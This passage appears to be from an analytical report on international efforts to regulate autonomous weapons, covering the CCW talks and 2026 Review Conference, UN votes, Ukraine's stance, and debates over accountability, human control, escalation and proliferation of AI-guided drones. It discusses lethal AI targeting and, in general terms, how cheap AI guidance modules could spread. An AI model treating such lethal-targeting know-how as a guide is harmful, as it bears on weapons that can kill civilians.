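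In a working paper for the session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, recommended two further rules for any treaty. One would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and the other would limit the rest to "military objectives by nature". That category includes tanks and military aircraft but not houses or civilian lorries, which become lawful targets only when an army puts them to military use.

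Under these two rules, Ukraine could keep using interceptors that attack Shaheds, even if no person approved each attack, but not drones that search for soldiers. Drones that choose their own targets among supply convoys could lawfully attack armoured vehicles but not an ordinary lorry carrying ammunition, so their software would have to distinguish between them.

The September report might have gone further without late changes. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, adds that diplomats from the two countries made the changes in the last 15 hours and also deleted wording that required the weapons to be "predictable and reliable".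 Both articles seem to rely on the same reporting, which cites anonymous sources. However, Austria said openly at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations, which it did not name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone.

The dropped review requirement is the provision most relevant to Ukraine. If it had required a person to review each target before the attack, it would have ruled out interceptors that operate with a human only on the loop, the kind Hrytseniuk described. Allowing people to review a whole class of targets beforehand would have changed much less.

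Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report that states had agreed on did not fully reflect the group's progress but was still a sufficient basis for negotiations. Austria took the same view and warned that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not resolve anything. Russia also welcomed the report, but told the meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that the group should remain a forum for discussion.

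### The Review Conference of November 2026

Russia blocked the conference's agenda on its opening day, 16 November, in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiating a treaty within a year. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a less ambitious proposal for a binding protocol by 2028.

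*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how that proposal was weakened. By Thursday evening, its main parts were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. On Friday it became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. Under the text on the screen at about two on Saturday morning, states would still negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

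The parties accepted this version shortly before five on 21 November. They are to finish the work by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might view it less favourably. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. The decision does not rule out a binding deal, but every party, including Russia, would have to consent.

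Accounts differ on how far the United States was responsible for this. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both powers. Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian said Russia was filibustering in bad faith, while the American delegates were looking for a compromise. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's report, adds that the United States was still reluctant to accept a binding treaty. The two accounts are compatible, since an American delegation could work hard for an agreement and also want it to be weak. Because Russia objected, the United States did not have to block anything alone.

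### Votes in the General Assembly

All UN members, including those outside the CCW, can vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. Each year from 2023 to 2025, a large majority supported a resolution on autonomous weapons. The table gives the votes in the First Committee, where all members first vote on disarmament texts. The full Assembly adopted each resolution in December of the same year.

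| Resolution | Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Against | For |
| 79/62 | 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Against | For |
| 80/57 | 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Against |

In the first resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them. In the second, it set up consultations in New York, which took place in May 2025 and were open to every member state. In the third, it urged the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. All three are recommendations, so voting in favour did not oblige a state to change its weapons.

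The American vote against the 2025 resolution was an early sign of trouble for the Review Conference. Russia had opposed earlier resolutions, but the United States had not. Campaigners find the CCW frustrating because one state can block a text in Geneva even when more than 150 support it in New York.

Ukraine did not vote against any of the three resolutions, but it may have abstained or been absent. A general claim that Ukraine backs such resolutions would need support from its recorded vote in each year.

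### Ukraine's position and the use of its war as an argument

Ukraine has been less visible in these talks than its use of AI-equipped drones would suggest. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2026) lists five working papers for the expert group's 2026 sessions, submitted by Egypt, Türkiye, the chair, the Red Cross and the Human Flag Association, and none by Ukraine. Few parties have as much recent experience with such drones, and a Ukrainian paper on how operators supervise interceptors, for instance, would have given the group evidence it badly needs.

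The best indication of Ukraine's position is one line in Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian report, which lists Ukraine among the European and NATO states that "expressed support or willingness for a new protocol" at the Review Conference. But the same summary reports that Britain, France, Germany and Türkiye resisted being bound by a new law. If those four are also counted as willing, "willingness" can mean a very weak commitment. The line shows that Ukraine did not openly oppose a protocol, but not whether it would accept a ban on drones that choose their own human targets or a requirement that a person approve each attack.

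Because the talks required consensus and Russia was certain to object, Ukraine could also support a protocol alongside its European partners with little risk of a rule affecting its own weapons. Its government may sincerely want such a rule, especially one that also restrains Russia, but its support has not yet been tested.

Delegates have based arguments on weapons already in use, but have not always named the war in Ukraine. Brazil's representative told the Review Conference that these "are not weapons of the future" and that the rules were late. The Dutch briefing says similarly that the group began with a concern about the future and now faces "a topic of today". Both statements were meant to urge faster work. At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia, Britain, Austria and China were the first four states to comment on the expert group's report, and none mentioned Ukraine. Austria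 spoke only of rapid advances in technology. Russia said that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could reduce harm, but it gave no example from its own war.

Diplomats have practical reasons not to mention the war. A delegation that cited a particular Ukrainian or Russian weapon would have to defend a disputed account of how it works, in negotiations that required Russia's agreement. Advocates who aren't negotiating have been freer to claim that the war is developing faster than the rules.

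In the same September statement, Russia called human control "an important element" in complying with the law and said that each state should decide what form the control takes. But the Russian drones whose wreckage had no antenna could not have been recalled by radio. Russia could reply that someone exercised control before launch by choosing the area or programming the targets. Under so loose a standard, a government can endorse human control in Geneva and use almost any weapon at the front. Ukraine's statements of support are no better as evidence of what its own drones do.

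## What advocates and analysts conclude from the war

Campaigners, lawyers and defence analysts have drawn four main conclusions from the war in Ukraine. They argue that the technology is developing faster than the rules, that a wrongful attack may leave nobody accountable, that wars will start or escalate more easily, and that autonomous weapons will spread to other states and armed groups. Ukrainians who fight with these weapons share some of these fears, but many also see autonomy as a means of survival.

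### Technology and rules

In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning the autonomous targeting of people by machines (The Standard, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*). According to Kokhanovskyy, Ukrainian forces had crossed that line near Bakhmut two years earlier, so the two leaders apparently did not consider his account proven. In November, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure to act at the Review Conference would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to rapidly advancing technology.

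Both warnings rest on the assumption that the technology is moving faster than the talks. That is true of guidance software. Ukrainian machine vision went from "raw" to passing the Defence Ministry's trials in 16 months, while the talks in Geneva began in 2017 and may run until 2028. There is less evidence that it is true of software that chooses its own targets.

Some people infer that rules cannot work, and others that states need them urgently. Neither conclusion follows from the speed of the technology alone.

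Andrew Hoskins, a professor of AI, memory and war at the University of Edinburgh, comes close to concluding that rules cannot restrain a desperate government. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, from August 2026, he said that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible" and that international law will always clash with that to some extent. Peter Asaro of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, made much the same observation about desperate countries in 2024, in AOL's *Threat of 'killer robots' in Ukraine increasingly realistic, warns expert*, but he concluded that a treaty was possible and necessary. The pace of engineering does not settle their disagreement.

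McAuliffe (2026) worries in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* that battlefield incentives will "completely push aside human targeting". Ukraine is a partial test of that concern. Few countries have faced stronger incentives of this kind, yet CSIS found that people were still making the decisions to strike. UNITED24 Media reports that Defence Ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stage of an interception. Ukraine has therefore limited autonomy without a treaty, though it may keep those limits only until the software makes fewer mistakes.

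The difficulty of checking compliance is a better reason to doubt that rules will work. Mako points out that armies are used to writing rules for a piece of equipment, buying it and maintaining it, whereas a software update can greatly expand what a drone does a week after delivery. Two drones could look identical to an inspector even though only one waits for approval. That problem would remain even if the technology stopped improving. Mako therefore prefers international standards for testing and accountability to a total ban, which he thinks adversaries might ignore or circumvent.

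The ICRC is also asking for less than a total ban. Its representative, named as Gisel in Al-Monitor (2026), said bans were essential for only two categories of autonomous weapon. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, had described them in Swissinfo's *We have a unique opportunity to regulate autonomous weapons* (2024) as weapons whose effects are unpredictable and weapons that directly target people. A rule against targeting people would not need rewriting each time recognition software improved.

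Asaro cites the precedent of chemical weapons, which people also once thought inevitable but states later banned. The ban shows that states can give up a weapon that armies have already used. But they did so after gas had caused great suffering in the First World War, and inspectors can look for chemical stocks more easily than for a change in code.

The ICRC's position paper for the 2026 talks argued that the risks will be far harder to contain once states have widely deployed these weapons. The case for urgency needs this premise, because if technology is merely moving quickly, negotiators might reasonably wait, since a detailed definition written today could soon be obsolete. Ukraine gives the ICRC's argument some support, because soldiers who depend on a weapon and companies that sell it will resist losing it. Ukrainian units already use more than 70 kinds of weapon with AI or machine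 vision, and officials have discussed with manufacturers whether to relax the restrictions.

The slow pace in Geneva also has a cause unrelated to technology, the consensus rule, which let a few governments hold back the rest. By the middle of the Review Conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Governments had understood the subject well enough to take a position. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had already told states they had a procedural alternative if consensus failed.

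### Brovdi's warning

Robert Brovdi, known as "Madyar", commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces. In September 2026 he told The Telegraph that humanity was losing control and called autonomous drones "the plague of the third millennium", according to 24 Kanal's *"Человечество теряет контроль"* (2026), a Russian-language report by a Ukrainian broadcaster. According to the report, he argued that combining AI with drones and robots creates a weapon that people will struggle to control.

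A second report, by 24 Kanal, says that people still make the decisions and fly the drones, and neither it nor the first report mentions Brovdi's drones disobeying commands. Brovdi's direct quotations are about politics. He was worried about the race to control AI and the failure of "two polar worlds" to agree on slowing it down. Amir (2026), in *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*, likewise presents the warning as partly about AI as a "digital panopticon", a system that watches everyone.

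His warning still deserves attention because a drone commander has little to gain by making drones sound dangerous to humanity. It is good evidence that a senior Ukrainian officer shares the campaigners' fear, but it does not show how often autonomous drones go wrong. The two reports do not mention any rule he would accept for his own forces.

### Who answers for a wrongful attack

Mako asks whether the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander or the state is accountable when software selects and attacks a target. Campaigners often call this an accountability gap. They argue that the law punishes people for decisions, and that with an autonomous weapon nobody decided to attack the particular victim.

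Existing law partly answers the question of who is responsible for an attack. Hinds told Swissinfo that humanitarian law applies to any weapon, so "there is no regulatory gap" in that sense, and that commanders remain responsible for every attack. *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), a booklet from the Swiss humanitarian organisation Geneva Call, sets out how responsibility is assigned in Ukraine's case. The state is responsible for violations by its armed forces. Individual operators can be criminally liable for unlawful attacks, as can commanders who order them or who fail to act when they knew or should have known. Other personnel may be held responsible for assisting or for failing to report. The booklet does not list developers or manufacturers among those responsible.

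Autonomy leaves the state's responsibility almost unchanged, since it does not matter which soldier or program picked the target. Criminal liability is harder to establish, because the rule about what a commander should have known concerns crimes by subordinates, and software cannot commit a crime. A prosecutor would have to show that the commander's own decision to launch was unlawful. Hinds suggested asking whether it was reasonable to rely on the system and whether the commander took all feasible precautions.

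The answer depends on what the commander could have known about the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in a briefing for talks in Geneva that armies are adopting military AI faster than they can test it, and that the battlefield has become a testing ground. If nobody has measured how often a drone mistakes a civilian van for an army truck, a commander can truthfully claim not to have known the error rate. The law could treat launching an untested drone as reckless, but a rule requiring tests beforehand would be much easier to enforce. This is a good reason to hold, as Hinds does, both that existing law applies and that states still need new binding rules.

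In the case of the Russian drone attack that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, the accountability gap is mostly a lack of evidence. The drone reportedly headed for propane tanks at a petrol station but hit a wall and exploded before reaching them, according to *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026). Experts described it as experimental. To judge a commander who sent an experimental weapon into a city, a court would not need to reconstruct how the software chose the tanks. It would need to know who the commander was and what the orders were, and Mako notes that autonomous drones may leave no operator logs or video.

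The manufacturer's role is even weaker. Gordon (2026) reports in *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* that the drone carried an Nvidia computer, although Nvidia does not sell these computers directly to Russia and they are easy to buy from resellers. Nvidia may owe the public better controls on resale, but it did not choose the target or the city.

### A few seconds to cancel

During the Review Conference, the ICRC urged states to preserve "meaningful human control". Campaigners generally take this to mean that a person understands and influences an attack enough to be held responsible for it. Whether a supervisor who can only cancel an attack has that much control depends on the target and on what people decided beforehand.

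An interceptor flying at 200 miles an hour covers about 450 metres in five seconds. A supervisor with only those five seconds to stop it might keep it from hitting an obviously wrong aircraft, if the picture is clear and the link works, but could not check ten interceptors at once. Most of the control lies in earlier choices, such as which objects the software may attack, in what airspace and for how long. Those choices may be enough if a crew has cleared the airspace and the software attacks only Shaheds. They are not enough for an attack on soldiers, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded at the last moment, and the law then forbids the attack.

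Requiring human approval does not guarantee control either. Hoskins told UNITED24 Media that the idea of a human in the loop was "nonsensical", because operators face constant pressure to defer to a faster machine that appears to have authority. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* raises the same concern about Avengers, a Ukrainian system that analyses video and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still validate the targets, and the article's question is when tired analysts begin to "rubber-stamp" them. That maximum is about one asset every 50 seconds, day and night. It would overwhelm one analyst but not a large staff, so the rate alone is not evidence that review has become a formality.

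As a better measure, the article proposes how often people overrule the software. An approval rate near 100 percent under a heavy workload would be a warning sign, but the article gives no approval rate for Ukraine. Hoskins also claims more than his objection supports. Pressure to agree makes human review unreliable, but reviewers can still catch some errors, as when people noticed that software had classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian.

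Defenders of supervised autonomy argue that waiting for human approval can lead to deaths. The Cipher Brief describes Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor designed to destroy drones without a person approving each attack. It argues that requiring approval during a mass raid could cause more military and civilian casualties than letting the system fire under rules set in advance. Hrytseniuk made a similar point about speed. The article adds that American policy already permits such supervised weapons for urgent defence. If the description of Octopus is right, the Defence Ministry's requirement that a person verify targets probably does not cover every interceptor.

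The argument is strong in principle, because a Shahed that gets through can kill a family, while an interceptor that hits the wrong drone usually destroys only that drone. But nobody has shown how many Shaheds get through because of the delay for approval. In the June 2026 trial in Kharkiv Oblast, an operator selected the target and ordered the strike, and the interceptor still destroyed it. That single interception is little evidence of what would happen in a raid by hundreds of drones. Comparing the same interceptor with and without approval, against similar raids, would show how many deaths the delay causes. Even a large difference would justify dropping approval only for attacks on drones.

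### Would these weapons make war more likely?

One fear about escalation is that machines will react to each other too quickly for people to intervene. Mako compares this to a "flash crash", in which automated trading sends share prices plunging within minutes. If one country deploys swarms that attack without approval, its rival has to automate its defences, and a false alarm could then become a battle before either government knows about it.

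The other fear is that autonomous weapons could lower the threshold for conflict by making it seem less risky, as the UN and the ICRC warned in their first joint appeal, in 2023. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that replacing soldiers makes it easier for a government to win domestic support for war, and recommends requiring a significant human presence on the battlefield. Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister, spoke of an "Oppenheimer moment" and an uncontrollable arms race, according to an article on Ukraine in War Room (2025), a US Army War College publication.

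Ukraine loses many of the people it keeps on the battlefield. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week, according to The Cipher Brief, and front-line units were at 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, the country's former commander-in-chief, said in February 2026 that using people in the most heavily contested zones had become "a real suicide mission", according to The National (2026). He also said that superior numbers of conventional weapons no longer guarantee control of a battlefield. Danylo Tsvok of the Defence Ministry's AI centre said that faster decisions were a matter of "our survival", in an interview quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026). A large country may be less willing to attack a small one that can hold it off with machines.

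The war does not show which side is right about escalation. Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022, before either army had AI-guided drones in large numbers, and it accepted enormous losses. Autonomous weapons therefore did not make the decision to invade easier, and Ukraine did not yet have them as a deterrent. A war already at full intensity also cannot show whether autonomous weapons might start one by accident. A tense border between two countries at peace, with automated defences on both sides, would be a better test.

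The war does provide evidence of a wartime arms race. Jamming led engineers to develop terminal guidance, and both armies also turned to fibre-optic cables. According to Euromaidan Press, Kyrylo Budanov of the president's office said in April 2026 that simply adding more drones no longer fundamentally changed the battlefield, and that AI and autonomy would define the next phase. Each side has a reason to automate because the other is doing so. This supports part of Mako's argument, though not the part about accidents.

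There is also real evidence that machines protect soldiers, but most of it concerns remote control. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukrainian robots held front-line positions for 45 days in late 2025. People steered them from safe places and had to reload them every 48 hours. Autonomy would help where control links fail or pilots are scarce, but these robots replaced infantry without it.

Some Ukrainian officials expect a larger benefit. Mykhailo Fedorov told Kramer that robots would eventually do all the fighting and that societies would come to see large human losses as unsustainable. Hrytseniuk had suggested that autonomy might make large wars impossible. But Fedorov's plan at the time relied on killing more people. He wanted to raise Russian casualties from about 35,000 a month to more than 50,000, which he thought would halt the invasion. There is no sign yet that a war between machines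 would lead a government to stop fighting.

### How the weapons could spread

Guterres and Spoljaric urged states to set limits before the weapons "proliferated beyond control", Al-Monitor reported. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch expects autonomous weapons to also reach police forces and border guards, according to *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, warns that automated force will do the most harm to the people least able to build or resist it.

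Inexpensive parts are the most plausible way that armed groups could acquire autonomous guidance. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies train small AI models on small datasets so that the models can run on inexpensive chips. The companies also build guidance as separate modules that fit many kinds of drone and ground robot. Some of the training data comes from social media, where anyone can collect it. An armed group that already flies commercial drones might therefore add guidance without designing a new aircraft. *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that the low cost of drones makes it likelier that terrorists will obtain them. Making a drone choose targets reliably is much harder than buying one, but a group that does not care whom it kills may not need reliability.

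Battlefield data could help others too, but the known sharing is narrow. Ukraine's Defence Ministry opened Avengers Labs, a platform with a large set of labelled combat footage, to the country's own defence companies, according to OECD's *Ukraine Grants Defense Firms Access to AI Platform for Autonomous Military Drones*, a machine-written summary. That footage could help a foreign army only if someone leaked it or a company exported software trained on it.

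Ukraine has begun exporting drones. Daily Maverick (2026) reports that the Pentagon chose two Ukrainian companies for a $1.1 billion programme to mass-produce cheap attack drones, and that Ukraine made an estimated 4.5 million drones in 2025. An industry that size will look for foreign customers, especially if the war ends. But Daily Maverick does not describe the drones in the American programme as autonomous, and the United States could develop autonomous weapons without Ukraine's help.

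Russia has copied at least the organisation of Ukraine's drone forces. Brovdi said that Russia's drone forces had passed 100,000 people and were following the Ukrainian example, The Kyiv Independent reported. Russia has been developing its own software. Its V2U drone, which uses computer vision to find targets, combines Chinese components with American processors, according to UNITED24 Media. In CSIS's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*, a podcast about her later research, Bondar discusses her finding that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous system in combat.

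These facts support the usual Ukrainian reply that restraint by Ukraine alone would not stop the spread of autonomous weapons, because Russia would keep its own and resellers would still have the chips. The technology was also spreading before the full-scale war. The 2024 article carried by AOL cites a UN report that forces in Libya may have used a Turkish Kargu-2 drone to attack retreating fighters in 2020, although the manufacturer denied that it could operate that way.

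The reply is a sound argument against Ukraine disarming alone, but not against a rule that also binds Russia or against limits on what Ukraine sells. Ukraine cannot control the supply of chips, but it can decide who receives its combat footage and which software leaves the country. For instance, it could export interceptors that recognise only drones and withhold models trained to recognise people.
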